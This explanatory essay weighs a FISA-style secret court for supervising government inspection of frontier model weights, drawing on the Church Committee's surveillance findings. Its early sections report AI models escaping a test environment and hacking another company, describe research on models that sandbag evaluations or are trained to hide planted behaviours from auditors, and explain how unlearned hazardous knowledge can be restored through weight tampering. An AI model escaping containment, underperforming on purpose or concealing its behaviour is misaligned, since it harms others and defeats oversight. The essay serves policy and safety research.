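# Court Oversight of Government Access to Frontier Model Weights and the Example of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court

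## What are model weights, and what would it mean for a government to inspect them?

Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, belong to a handful of companies. Governments want to know what these models can do, but they can't always find out by asking the models questions. A deeper inspection would examine a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output. This would expose trade secrets and perhaps state secrets, so a court supervising the inspection would do much of its work out of public view, as the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court already does in the United States.

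The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, or FISA court, is a federal court that rules on the government's applications for foreign intelligence surveillance. It has done so in secret since 1978, nearly always after hearing only the government. Congress created the court partly because the Church Committee, a Senate committee led by Frank Church of Idaho, investigated the intelligence agencies in 1975 and 1976 and exposed years of spying on Americans. "The Church Committee's abuses" refers to the abuses the committee exposed.

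People often confuse ex parte proceedings with closed ones. In an ex parte proceeding, the judge hears only one side, which in the FISA court is the government. A closed proceeding excludes the public, but both sides may still be present. A police officer's application for an ordinary search warrant is ex parte, but the papers often become public later. When a judge clears the courtroom so that two companies can argue over a trade secret, the hearing is closed but not ex parte. FISA court hearings are normally both. Protecting a model's technical details is a reason to close a hearing, but hardly a reason to exclude the company that built the model, since it already knows those details.

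### Two terabytes

A language model is a very large calculation. Text goes in as numbers, the numbers pass through many layers of multiplication and addition, and a prediction of the next piece of text comes out. The weights are the numbers the calculation multiplies by. Training, a long and costly process of automatic adjustment, sets their values. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model or alter it by training it further.

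Engineers also call the weights parameters, and measure a model's size by how many it has. At two bytes per parameter, a model with one trillion parameters takes up about two terabytes, which fits on a single portable drive. In a study of how to protect weights from theft, the research institute RAND (2024) also put frontier models in the range of terabytes.

Copying a model's weights costs far less than producing them. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. A thief avoids that expense and needs only the computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, the plan of its layers, which the thief may be able to infer from the structure of the weights.

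The size of model weights helps the defender somewhat. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) lists it among the defender's main advantages. Two terabytes take about four and a half hours to cross a one-gigabit line, long enough for someone watching the traffic to cut the connection. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed sharply about whether caps on outgoing data work in practice. Such caps also cannot stop an authorised visitor from carrying the weights out on a drive.

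### Reasons to look

Cyber abilities are currently the most pressing reason. *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (O'Brien, 2026) reported that in July 2026 OpenAI's systems broke out of a testing environment and hacked into another AI company. The victim was Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. It announced the attack on July 16, and OpenAI disclosed days later that its own models had carried it out, according to *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The escape happened during internal testing, which inspectors never see if they can question only released products.

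According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a US executive order of June 2026 already focuses on models' cyber abilities. It sets up a classified benchmark to measure them. If a model crosses the benchmark's threshold, the order asks participating developers to give the government up to 30 days of access before trusted partners get it.

A government might also worry that a model has absorbed enough biology or chemistry to help someone build a weapon, and that the developer's safeguards hide that knowledge without removing it. It might suspect that somebody has trained a model to favour a foreign state and to deny it. Or it may care more about the developer's security than about the model, and it can check that security without examining the weights. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025)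 includes in-person inspections in one of its schemes for enforcing security standards on developers.

### Four levels of access

An inspection can take four forms, from shallowest to deepest: questioning the released model, questioning a version with its safeguards removed, studying the weights on the developer's premises, or taking a copy away. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) uses a related scale for outside testers, from black-box access (questions and answers only) through grey-box (a partial view of the internals) to white-box (a full view, with the ability to retrain the model).

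An inspector needs little more than a customer's account to question a released model, and access ends when the account closes. The inspector sees what customers see, including refusals and filters, and so cannot tell whether the model is unable to do something or is only blocked from doing it. The model is also already on sale by the time it is inspected. This kind of inspection poses almost no risk to the developer, but it could expose the public to a dangerous model that was wrongly judged safe.

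At the next level, the developer provides a "helpful-only" version of the model, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests, and turns off the filters that screen prompts and answers. It may also show the inspector the model's written reasoning. A failure to answer is then better evidence of what the model can do, though Charnock and colleagues point out that no sample of prompts can cover the vast range of possible ones. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), most outside evaluations today only question the model through an interface, without access to its internals. An ill-intentioned inspector could use the unrestrained model to help with a cyberattack. The developer can end this access at any time, but the inspector keeps the transcripts, some of which could contain instructions for causing harm.

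An inspector on the developer's premises can record the model's activations (the intermediate values it computes on the way to an answer), search them for signs of deception, and retrain the model to see what surfaces. The weights can stay where they are, because inspectors can work in a clean room, an isolated environment for sensitive material, or through an interface to the developer's own servers. Charnock and colleagues warn that this much access makes it easier to reverse-engineer the model. Inspectors also learn how the company works, and they keep that knowledge after their access to the weights ends. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that design know-how can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. An inspector who visits several developers may carry one firm's methods to the next.

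If the government takes a copy of the weights, it gets all of this on its own schedule, with its own classified tests, and out of the developer's sight. Officials could keep running the model long after the inspection, or retrain it for a purpose that nobody approved. A promise to delete the copy would be hard to verify, because copying a file leaves the original unchanged. Frontier models already run on government machines. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025), one of the American nuclear weapons laboratories, announced that OpenAI's o3 was running on Venado, a supercomputer on a classified network. That deployment was for research, and hosting a model doesn't necessarily give the government free use of its weights, because specialised hardware can in principle keep them encrypted even while the model runs.

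### What the weights reveal that questions do not

The case for letting inspectors do more than question a model rests mostly on experiments in which researchers changed the weights. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) took a small open model from Meta, with eight billion parameters, and applied eight methods for making it "unlearn" biology that could be used in weapons. They then tried to restore the knowledge with five kinds of attack through the prompt and six that tampered with the weights or activations. The original model answered 70% of a multiple-choice test on hazardous biology correctly. The most successful unlearning method cut that to 26%, about the level of guessing. The strongest prompt attack raised the score only to 28%, so an inspector who could only ask questions would have concluded that the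 knowledge was gone. The strongest tampering attack raised it to 66%. Another unlearning method kept the score to 36% under tampering, but the resulting model often struggled to write fluent text.

Inspection is harder when a model underperforms on purpose during tests, which researchers call sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest at the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body. One team prepared five models, two of which did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a hidden trigger, and a second team had to find those two. After 160 person-hours of questioning the models, reading transcripts and scanning activations, the second team judged one of the five correctly. It suspected all three models that were not sandbagging, and declared one of the sandbagging models the only one fit for deployment.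 The organisers then allowed retraining and another 80 person-hours, after which the team judged two of the five correctly.

That is still a poor score, but it understates the effect of retraining. Training on a single worked example restored the hidden ability of the sandbagger that the team had trusted. The team did not find time to try the same step on the other sandbagger, but later analysis showed that it would have raised that model's score on hacking exercises by 35 percentage points. Retraining also raised the scores of some honest models, so a jump does not prove concealment. This matters less to a government that cares more about the most a model can do than about whether anyone hid it. Taylor and colleagues caution that an ability locked behind a trigger may be easier to restore than one that a model conceals through its own reasoning.

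Looking inside a model without retraining it has a weaker record. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty, and trained them not to disclose it. An AI investigator examined every model 16 times with each set of tools and had ten guesses per attempt. With ordinary chat, it found the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool, which raised that to 58%, was a questioning tool in which a second AI wrote many varied openings for the model to continue as raw text, outside the usual chat format. Tools that read or adjusted the activations did worse than the best questioning tools. They helped on some of the easier models, but one that was meant to make the model more honest cut success to 22.3%.

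Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) found much the same in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, which studied models that used a fact while denying they knew it. One model gave advice suited to the user's gender but denied knowing the gender. Tools for examining a model's internals helped an AI auditor guess the secret, but writing the first words of the model's answer and letting the model finish the sentence helped more.

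Better auditors may change this. In November 2026 researchers reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could tell what small networks did by reading their raw weights, but critics disputed how much of this came from reading the weights and how much from running calculations. Liu and Yang (2026) separated the two in *Computation, not weight access*, using networks trained on simulated patient data with a known relationship planted in it. Without tools, Astra was reliable on networks of 353 weights but unreliable on networks of 3,457. With a tool for running calculations, it succeeded in all 39 attempts, on networks of up to 38,401 weights, and it did equally well when the tool exposed only a network's predictions. This is slim evidence about frontier models, because a trillion-parameter model is about 26 million times larger than the largest of these networks, and nobody can sweep through a language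 model's possible inputs as one can with twenty medical variables.

Overall, retraining the model and questioning it in unusual ways worked better in the experiments than simply reading its internals. Ordinary customers often cannot question a model in these ways, but a developer can allow it without handing over any weights. Retraining can also happen on the developer's machines. None of the gains required the government to hold a copy. The better argument for a copy is that a deceptive developer could give inspectors a tamer model than the one it uses itself. Inspectors on the premises could partly address this by checking that the file they study is the file in use.

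### The price of another copy

RAND warns that any additional copy of the weights gives thieves another target, which may be less secure than the developer's own copy. This applies to a copy in a government building. In 2024 RAND judged that the highest of its five security levels, meant to withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states, was out of reach. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) still counts protection against such attackers among the hardest problems in AI security. Some of RAND's experts wanted to limit access to the weights to a few dozen people at most, but a government copy would add its own administrators and analysts to the developer's.

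The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but RAND counted at least one leak, and arguably two, of models that were among the most capable of their time. In 2023, Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them online without having to hack into Meta.

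Nobody can recall a leaked model, and its safeguards offer little protection. The UK AI Security Institute found that a few dozen training examples can remove them in minutes, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026). The damage from a leak does shrink as freely downloadable models catch up. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts the best of these only several months behind the leading closed models, so a stolen model may stay ahead of them for about that long. That lead matters most for a model that its developer has not yet released, which is also the model a government has most reason to inspect.

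## What abuses did the Church Committee find, and what allowed them?

Officials, as well as thieves, can misuse private material held by a government, and the Church Committee spent more than a year documenting how. *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976), the second volume of the committee's final report, contains its main findings on domestic spying. FBI headquarters had built up more than 500,000 domestic intelligence files, and it opened 65,000 of them in 1972 alone. The Army kept files on an estimated 100,000 Americans, and once sent agents to a Halloween party for schoolchildren in Washington because a local "dissident" might attend. Many of the programmes began with a defensible aim, such as catching foreign spies, and then grew. The largest of these began with the collection of telegrams.

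### SHAMROCK

During the Second World War, military censors had access to every international telegram. The Army wanted to go on reading foreign governments' telegrams in peacetime, so on August 18, 1945 it sent two men to New York to ask the telegraph companies for permission to copy them. A Church Committee staff study, *National Security Agency Surveillance Affecting Americans*, reconstructs the visit from Army memoranda. An official at ITT refused. Western Union agreed to cooperate unless the Attorney General ruled the copying illegal. The Army's men then returned to ITT and suggested to a vice president that his company would not want to be the only one to refuse. ITT's president agreed, provided that the Attorney General found the programme lawful. RCA's president was also willing, but wanted to hear from the Attorney General first.

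The executives were afraid that the copying broke federal communications rules and that the telegraph workers' union would expose it. Army and Navy lawyers had approved the plan, but the executives doubted that a civil court would agree. The companies' own lawyers all advised them not to take part. The executives were apparently ready to ignore that advice if the Attorney General promised to protect them. The committee found no document showing that he did, but within two months all three companies were taking part. In March 1946 an Army officer wrote that Western Union and RCA had put themselves in "precarious positions" because nobody had established that the operation was legal.

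The main obstacle was section 605 of the Communications Act of 1934, which generally barred anyone who handled a telegram from divulging its contents. In 1947 the companies asked for new assurances. James Forrestal, the Secretary of Defense, told ITT and RCA that he spoke for President Truman and that they would not face prosecution, but warned that he could not bind his successors. In June 1948 his office asked Congress to relax section 605 so that agencies chosen by the President could obtain foreign governments' messages. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the change in a closed session, though not unanimously, and let its chairman decide whether to send it to the full Senate. Forrestal's representative did not want a public debate, and the bill went no further. Forrestal's successor repeated the assurances in 1949. They lapsed when Truman left office, but the companies relied on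 them for another 22 years, and the committee found no sign that they asked for new ones.

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, took over the programme when Truman created the agency in 1952. At first the volume of paper tape gave Americans some protection, because staff had to sort it by hand and probably could not select messages by content. RCA began switching to magnetic tape in 1963, and by 1964 the NSA could search RCA's telegrams electronically for the names of particular Americans. ITT soon switched too. Couriers carried the tapes to NSA headquarters in Maryland and back within a day until 1966, when the CIA rented an office in Manhattan, disguised as a television tape company, where the NSA could copy them. By the early 1970s analysts were reviewing about 150,000 telegrams a month. Western Union's international business supplied much less,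 mostly the messages of foreign targets.

The companies never asked what the NSA did with the telegrams, and the NSA never told them. In 1968 a Western Union vice president found the NSA's microfilm machine in his company's transmission room. When the company asked the courier to explain it, he said he worked for the Department of Defense and did not know the basis for the arrangement.

All three companies said they had acted from patriotism, and the committee found no evidence that the government had paid or favoured them. Patriotism can't be the whole explanation, since ITT refused until it heard that its competitors might agree. The House Committee on Government Operations' *Interception of International Telecommunications by the National Security Agency* traced such cooperation to the 1920s, when Western Union and another company gave coded telegrams to a secret government codebreaking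 office. The source is a letter by Herbert Yardley, who ran that office.

The committee nearly missed SHAMROCK. Snider (1999) recalls in *Recollections from the Church Committee's Investigation of NSA* that he and a colleague on the committee's staff made no progress for months before they found a passing reference to it in a CIA file in May 1975. The Secretary of Defense ended the programme that month. Snider received the Army memoranda about the 1945 meetings only in March 1976, four months after Senator Church had read the committee's account of SHAMROCK into the public record. The NSA said that a lower-level employee had been holding the file.

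### MINARET and the mail

The NSA used "watch lists" of words and names to select messages from the traffic it intercepted. Most of the names were foreign. In the early 1960s the FBI began adding Americans who had dealings with Cuba, and the Secret Service used the lists to look for threats to the President. The lists changed in October 1967, when the Army's intelligence chief asked the NSA whether foreign governments were influencing American peace groups and "Black Power" organisations. A senior NSA official called the request unprecedented.

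Over the next six years the agencies put about 1,200 Americans and American groups on this list, and the FBI supplied some 950 of the names. The NSA sent out about 2,000 reports as a result. The intercepted messages included plans for a peace concert and a correspondent's report from Southeast Asia to his magazine in New York. The Church Committee found no evidence that foreigners were giving the protesters significant support.

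In July 1969 the NSA gave the programme the codename MINARET and a charter whose aims included hiding the agency's role. Staff classified the reports Top Secret, gave them no serial numbers and left the NSA's name off them. The agency had already asked some recipients to destroy or return watch-list material within two weeks, a request it did not make even for its most sensitive legitimate intelligence.

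A second watch list dealt with drugs. In 1970 the federal narcotics bureau suspected that dealers were using telephone booths in New York to call South America. It concluded that it could not legally tap the booths, so it asked the NSA to monitor the international circuits instead. This gave the government access to calls from cities across the country, because the telephone system routed them through New York.

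Between 1953 and 1973, according to the Church Committee, the CIA opened and photographed nearly a quarter of a million first-class letters and built a computer index of almost one and a half million names from them. One letter was addressed to Richard Nixon, then a candidate for President. The FBI opened at least 130,000 letters in a separate programme that ended in 1966, and continued to receive information from the CIA's programme afterwards. In 1970 the heads of both agencies acknowledged to Nixon, in a signed document, that opening mail was illegal, but falsely claimed that it had stopped and proposed resuming it. Nixon agreed, then withdrew his approval five days later, but the CIA kept opening mail. CIA officials knew they were breaking the law, but worried only about what would happen if the public found out.

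### COINTELPRO

From 1956 to 1971, the FBI ran COINTELPRO, a program that went beyond surveillance and set out to disrupt groups and "neutralize" people the FBI considered dangerous. It did so partly because its leaders thought the law was too weak to control these groups and people. The name is short for "counterintelligence program", which the Church Committee's *Supplementary Detailed Staff Reports on Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976), the third volume of its final report, calls a misnomer for domestic covert action.

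Agents wrote anonymous letters to break up marriages and to get people fired. They falsely labelled members of violent groups as government informants, which exposed those members to attack. They also wrote to the leader of a Chicago street gang that the Black Panthers planned to kill him, in the hope that he would retaliate. One field office reported with satisfaction that its letter accusing an activist of infidelity had "contributed very strongly" to the end of her marriage.

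The FBI's campaign against Martin Luther King Jr. lasted from late 1963 until his death in 1968. After his "I Have a Dream" speech at the March on Washington, the bureau's Domestic Intelligence Division described him as the country's "most dangerous and effective Negro leader". The FBI hid microphones in his hotel rooms and mailed him a recording, with a note that he and his advisers read as a threat to release it unless he killed himself. It tried to discredit him with churches, universities, the press and foreign heads of state, and planned to promote a replacement of its choosing. In 1968 headquarters justified the campaign to its field offices on the grounds that King might one day abandon non-violence.

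### Five causes

The committee's evidence points to five causes of the abuses: no outside authorisation, vague standards, private companies willing to supply information, no limits on keeping or sharing it, and its political use. Their importance varied by programme.

The most obvious cause of the abuses was that the agencies needed no permission from outside the executive branch for any of the four programmes, or acted as if they needed none. The NSA's general counsel told the Church Committee that no statute limited the agency's interception work. He also maintained that the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, did not apply when the NSA intercepted Americans' international messages for foreign intelligence. Approval within the executive branch was also patchy. The board that set the NSA's tasks never formally approved the watch lists of Americans, and officials often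 ignored a rule, dating from 1940, that the Attorney General must approve warrantless wiretaps in writing beforehand. Victims could not sue over spying they knew nothing about. The law professor Philip Heymann told the committee in 1975 that secrecy weakens the checks that Congress, the courts and the public place on ordinary agencies.

Vague standards let officials widen their work without deciding to break a rule. "Foreign intelligence" had no fixed meaning, so officials could apply it to Americans protesting against a war. "Subversive" was just as vague. The FBI spent more than 25 years investigating whether the NAACP, the civil rights organisation, had Communist connections, although a report in the first year had found that it tended to avoid them. In another case, a field office concluded that one of Martin Luther King's advisers was not a Communist sympathiser. Headquarters ordered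 it to keep investigating because there was no substantial evidence that he was anti-Communist either.

Private companies' willingness to cooperate mattered most in SHAMROCK. If the companies had insisted on a court order or a change in the law, the government would have had to justify itself to a judge or to Congress. It went to Congress in 1948 only because the companies were pressing for protection, and it did not try again once they stopped asking. AI developers that voluntarily let officials test their models are in a comparable position, although they know far more about what the testers are doing than the SHAMROCK companies knew about the government's activities.

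Suppliers can also help an investigation. In 1975 the House committee approached the telegraph companies instead of the agencies. President Ford asked Western Union International to honour his claim of executive privilege and withhold its records, but according to the Committee on Government Operations, the company handed over an eight-year-old list of NSA targets. Executives from all three companies eventually testified, while the FBI agents and the NSA employee whom the House committee had summoned refused.

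Agencies could keep and share what they collected without limit, so each act of collection created a lasting risk. Until 1974 the NSA held files on about 75,000 Americans, many of whom had only been mentioned in an intercepted message, and its security office used the files for background checks. The FBI opened files on thousands of students so that it could consult the files if the students ever applied for government jobs. The NSA sent watch-list reports to the FBI, the CIA, the Secret Service and the Defense Department. It stopped in 1973, partly because it could not be certain what the other agencies were doing with the reports.

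The wish to use intelligence for political ends helped drive the abuses. The Church Committee found examples of political use under every President from Franklin Roosevelt to Nixon, Democrats and Republicans alike. Roosevelt had the FBI file the names of people who sent telegrams opposing his defence policy. Lyndon Johnson received reports from FBI electronic surveillance of political activity at the 1964 Democratic convention, and Nixon's wiretaps produced information about a Supreme Court justice. A witness who had coordinated a 1970 plan to expand domestic spying said officials would move from targeting "the kid with a bomb" to targeting the kid with a picket sign, and then the kid with the wrong bumper sticker.

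### The Keith case and the road to FISA

The courts had begun to intervene before the committee existed. In 1972 the Supreme Court decided *United States v. United States District Court*, known as the Keith case after the trial judge, Damon Keith. The government had tapped the telephones of three Americans without a warrant and later charged them with conspiring to destroy government property. It had no evidence of foreign involvement. Keith ruled the taps unlawful and ordered the government to disclose what it had overheard, and the Supreme Court upheld him. The justices held that the President's duty to protect the government did not allow him to wiretap domestic organisations without a warrant, but they left open whether he could wiretap foreign powers and their agents without one. They also suggested that Congress could set different rules for security cases than for ordinary crime, and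 could send sensitive applications to a specially designated court.

The ruling concerned wiretaps, but it worried the NSA. In September 1973 the Justice Department asked the FBI how the ruling affected the watch lists. FBI Director Clarence Kelley answered that the NSA's reports were not electronic surveillance as the Court had meant it, because the NSA had not singled anyone out. The Church Committee found this hard to defend, because the FBI had supplied the names. On October 1 Attorney General Elliot Richardson told the NSA that the watch lists were legally questionable, and the agency dropped them that autumn.

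Fear of exposure also helped end the watch lists. The government had just abandoned a prosecution to avoid revealing in court that the NSA had intercepted defendants' messages. But no judge had ruled on the lists and no statute forbade them, so the executive could have revived them at any time.

The committee therefore wanted legislation. It recommended a charter for the NSA and judicial warrants for electronic surveillance, mail opening and break-ins directed at Americans. It also recommended that the NSA not ask communications companies for messages it could not lawfully obtain by other means.

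President Ford's administration proposed a surveillance bill in 1976, and President Carter signed a later version, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), in October 1978. The Church Committee's work directly influenced the debate. The Senate Intelligence Committee's published hearings on the bill, *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978*, reprint the Church Committee's findings on intrusive techniques and political abuse. FISA created the FISA court and required its approval for most electronic surveillance inside the United States for foreign intelligence.

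### What a warrant court can and cannot fix

A warrant court provides the outside authorisation that was missing, but only for the methods that the law requires it to review. The 1978 act covered electronic surveillance but not the opening of mail, and Congress did not add physical searches until 1994. Most of COINTELPRO would have fallen entirely outside the court's review because it used methods that need no warrant, such as sending malicious letters. In a random sample of domestic intelligence cases, the Church Committee found that 83% involved informants and 5% involved electronic surveillance.

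A court can fix the problem of vague standards only if Congress gives it a definite test. FISA required probable cause that the target was a foreign power or its agent, and an American's political speech alone could not meet that test. If the law had only repeated the Army's 1967 request for signs of foreign "influence", a judge would have had little ground for refusing an application.

The act set some limits by requiring minimisation, meaning court-approved rules on what the government may keep, search and share. But a judge who enforces these rules depends heavily on the agency's own account of what it did, and the late discovery of the SHAMROCK memoranda shows how incomplete such an account can be.

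A warrant court has little control over companies that cooperate willingly, because it rules on applications, and an agency that reaches a private understanding with a company may never file one. FISA made unauthorised electronic surveillance a crime, but the executive branch decides whom to prosecute, and in 1947 Forrestal had promised the telegraph companies that they would not be prosecuted.

Political use of surveillance is even harder for a court to prevent. A judge sees the reason officials give for a wiretap but usually doesn't see what a President's staff do with the results months later. The FBI justified much of its interest in King by pointing to suspected Communists among his advisers. Under a loose enough standard, that justification might have satisfied a judge who heard only from the FBI.

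## How does the FISA court decide an application?

When the FBI wants to tap the telephone of a suspected foreign agent in the United States, it normally needs approval from one of the eleven judges of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. They are federal trial judges from around the country who do this work alongside their usual cases. According to the court, one of them is on duty in Washington each week and handles most of what comes in. That judge rules alone on ordinary applications.

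### Who the judges are

The Chief Justice of the United States chooses all eleven of the court's judges. They must come from at least seven federal court regions, called circuits, and at least three must live in the Washington area so that someone can handle emergencies. They may serve for up to seven years and, under the statute reprinted in OpenJurist's *50 USC 1803*, only once. The court began with seven judges, and Congress raised the number to eleven in 2001, according to the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts.

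Critics object that one person, the Chief Justice, picks an entire secret court. A Chief Justice who serves more than seven years will have chosen every member. The usual reply is that a President nominated each of these judges, and the Senate confirmed them, for the trial courts they come from. This answers only part of the objection, because several hundred judges have the same qualification, and confirmation to a trial court does not explain why the Chief Justice picked these eleven.

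It is also hard for outsiders to tell whether the choice of judges has tilted the court. TRAC's *The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court* profiles the judges using their records in their home courts, because their FISA decisions were secret. The ban on second terms is probably a better safeguard than confirmation, since it gives judges no reason to rule with reappointment in mind.

Because the judges change every week, the court's staff lawyers, called legal advisors, do much of the preparation. They work for the court and not for the government. Walton (2013), then the presiding judge, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the court was nonetheless housed in the Justice Department's headquarters until 2009, when it moved to a secure space in the federal courthouse.

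A review court of three judges, also chosen by the Chief Justice, hears appeals from the FISA court. On an ordinary application only the government can appeal, because it is the only party. The review court did not meet until 2002, 24 years after Congress created it. Chin (2021), in *Introducing Independence to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court*, describes twelve government lawyers in a secure room, with the Solicitor General arguing and nobody on the other side. One judge remarked that a reader of the transcript might think the FISA court was the opponent. Appeals have stayed rare, and of more than 100 declassified opinions from the two courts between 1981 and 2018, only four came from the review court, according to *Procedural Protections in a Secret Court*.

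### One application, from draft to order

Suppose FBI agents believe that an American engineer is passing secrets to a foreign government. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) lists what their application must contain. They must identify or describe the engineer and swear to the facts that make them think he is an agent of a foreign power and uses the telephone they want to tap. They must also state what information they want, how long they want to listen, and how they will limit what they collect and keep about Americans.

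The FBI has its own accuracy check, the Woods procedures, under which agents must keep a file with a supporting document for every factual claim in the application. A Justice Department lawyer then prepares the application for the court.

The court first sees an unsigned draft, or "read copy", which the government must normally submit at least seven days before it wants a ruling. To prevent the government from shopping for a friendly judge, the court's staff withhold the duty judge's name until the Friday evening before the duty week, after the deadline for drafts has passed.

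One of the legal advisors reads the draft and usually has questions, which the advisor asks the Justice Department over a secure telephone line. *US judge says FISA court not 'rubber stamp' for US intelligence agencies* (Swift, 2026) gives typical examples from James Boasberg, a former presiding judge, such as how the government knows that the target, rather than his wife, will use the computer, and whether the contact could have been innocent. The advisor then writes an analysis for the judge, pointing out any weaknesses and sometimes suggesting a shorter order or extra reporting.

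The judge reads both documents and tells the staff whether he or she is inclined to approve the application or wants more facts, conditions or a hearing. The staff pass this view to the government, which can add information, narrow its request, ask for a hearing to argue against a condition, or drop the request. If there is a hearing, the Justice Department lawyer and a witness from the agency that wants the surveillance attend. Only the final version of the application carries the required signatures, including the Attorney General's approval.

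This exchange lets a judge repair a weak application without formally refusing it, so counts of refusals are by themselves a poor measure of how strict the court is. The exchange also depends heavily on the people involved. Walton noted that the number of hearings varied partly with individual judges' preferences, and the engineer has no lawyer there to insist on a hearing.

The legal test is fairly narrow, and the judge does not decide whether tapping the telephone is wise. According to the official text on GovInfo, the judge "shall enter an ex parte order" if the application meets the statute's requirements. The most important is probable cause, which means good reason to believe something and falls well short of proof. The judge must find probable cause that the engineer is an agent of a foreign power and that he is using or about to use the telephone.

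The finding also rests on "the facts submitted by the applicant". A judge can notice a gap or a contradiction in the FBI's account and ask about it, but has no investigators to discover what the FBI left out. If the engineer's suspicious meetings were really with his brother-in-law, the judge will probably learn this only if the FBI knows it and says so.

A tap on the engineer's telephone will also pick up his conversations with his wife, colleagues and dentist. The judge must approve the minimisation rules for those conversations along with the tap. If the rules seem too loose, the judge can tighten them or order the government to report back. The judge may also check later how the FBI acquired, kept and shared information about Americans.

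For an American target, the order lasts up to 90 days. To continue the surveillance, the FBI must apply again, often to a different judge, who can read the earlier judge's notes and the staff's analysis. Rotating judges is meant to give the case a fresh review, but this helps less when every judge relies on the same agency for the facts. Four judges in turn approved surveillance of Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, on applications in which the Justice Department's inspector general later found serious errors.

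In an emergency, the Attorney General can authorise surveillance before getting a court order, but must have someone tell a judge at the time and must apply for an order within seven days. Minimisation rules apply from the start. The official text on GovInfo sets the same deadline for emergency searches of property. The Attorney General can also approve, without the court, up to a year of monitoring of communication lines that only foreign powers use, after certifying under oath that the monitoring is unlikely to pick up Americans' communications.

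### Approving the rules instead of the target

The court began reviewing whole surveillance programmes in earnest in 2008, when Congress added Section 702 to FISA. Section 702 lets the government make American communications companies hand over the messages of foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each person. Instead, the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence, who heads the intelligence agencies, send the court a certification that covers a programme for up to a year.

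The certification comes with minimisation, targeting and querying procedures. The targeting procedures govern how analysts decide whether a person is a foreigner outside the United States. The querying procedures govern how officials search the collected messages, including searches for the names of Americans who wrote to a target. The judge decides whether all of these comply with the statute and the Fourth Amendment.

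The review takes longer than a duty week. The government usually submits a draft about a month before the final version, and several legal advisers study it. The court normally also appoints an outside adviser. If the rules fall short, the judge orders the government either to correct them within 30 days or to stop, or not begin, the affected surveillance. Once the judge approves the rules, officials send directives to the companies, and analysts choose the targets.

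*The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) gives the official estimate of Section 702 targets in 2025 as 349,823. The government chose these targets, and no judge had to consider the evidence about any one of them.

A yearly approval can outlast the law behind it. Section 702 lapsed on June 12, 2026 because Congress had not renewed it, but the surveillance continued because existing approvals stay valid until they expire. The court had approved the latest certifications on March 17, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute that campaigns for limits on surveillance. As of November 18, it was unclear whether Congress would revive Section 702 through the annual defence bill. Without a renewal, the government will generally need an individual order for each target once the current approval expires in March 2027.

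Programme reviews leave a better public record than individual applications. Boasberg said that when he approved surveillance of a suspected spy, he signed the order and wrote no opinion. The court explains its Section 702 rulings in writing, and the government has declassified many of them. The public can therefore learn much about how the court interprets the rules, but almost nothing about how it judges individual suspects.

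Some of the people who know the court best doubt that judges should be approving programmes. James Robertson, who resigned from the court in 2005 in protest at the Bush administration's warrantless wiretaps, later said that reviewing programmes had turned the court into "something like an administrative agency", making and approving rules for others to follow. Chin also quotes James Baker, an intelligence lawyer and staunch defender of FISA, who thought the work had reached the limits of what anyone could reasonably expect of a court.

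Judges in ordinary courts normally review a government rule because somebody who objects to it has sued, and that person's lawyers have every reason to find its flaws. In a Section 702 review, the judge has to think of most of the objections, with help from the staff and perhaps an outside adviser.

### Why the target hears nothing

The government's main reason for ex parte hearings is that a spy who learns of a planned wiretap will stop using the telephone, or use it to mislead whoever is listening. The intelligence agencies' public guide, *The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court*, gives this reason and points out that judges approve criminal wiretaps ex parte too. Foreign intelligence applications also contain classified information, which the government does not want to show to a suspected foreign agent.

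Griffin Bell, President Carter's Attorney General and a former judge, gave Congress further arguments when it was considering the FISA bill in 1978. He testified that the executive branch had its own safeguards, that surveillance decisions had to be quick, and that the government would tell the court less if an opponent might leak the information. He said he did not see "how we [could] have an adversary proceeding".

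The risk of warning the target is a good reason to exclude the target from the hearing, but a weaker reason to exclude a lawyer who has a security clearance and never speaks to the target. Bell's concerns about speed and leaks do apply to such a lawyer, but they are about how to run the hearing, and a court can reduce the risk of delays and leaks by choosing the lawyer carefully and setting deadlines.

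Companies that receive the court's orders have to know about the surveillance to carry it out, so they can contest it, and a few have. In 2007 Yahoo refused to obey directives under the law that preceded Section 702. The court took written arguments from both sides and ruled for the government, and the review court agreed. In 2022 another company, whose name is still secret, challenged a Section 702 directive and won. The court modified the directive, and the review court upheld that decision in 2023. The FISA court can therefore hear both sides in secret when the opposing party already knows about the surveillance.

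### The challenge that rarely comes

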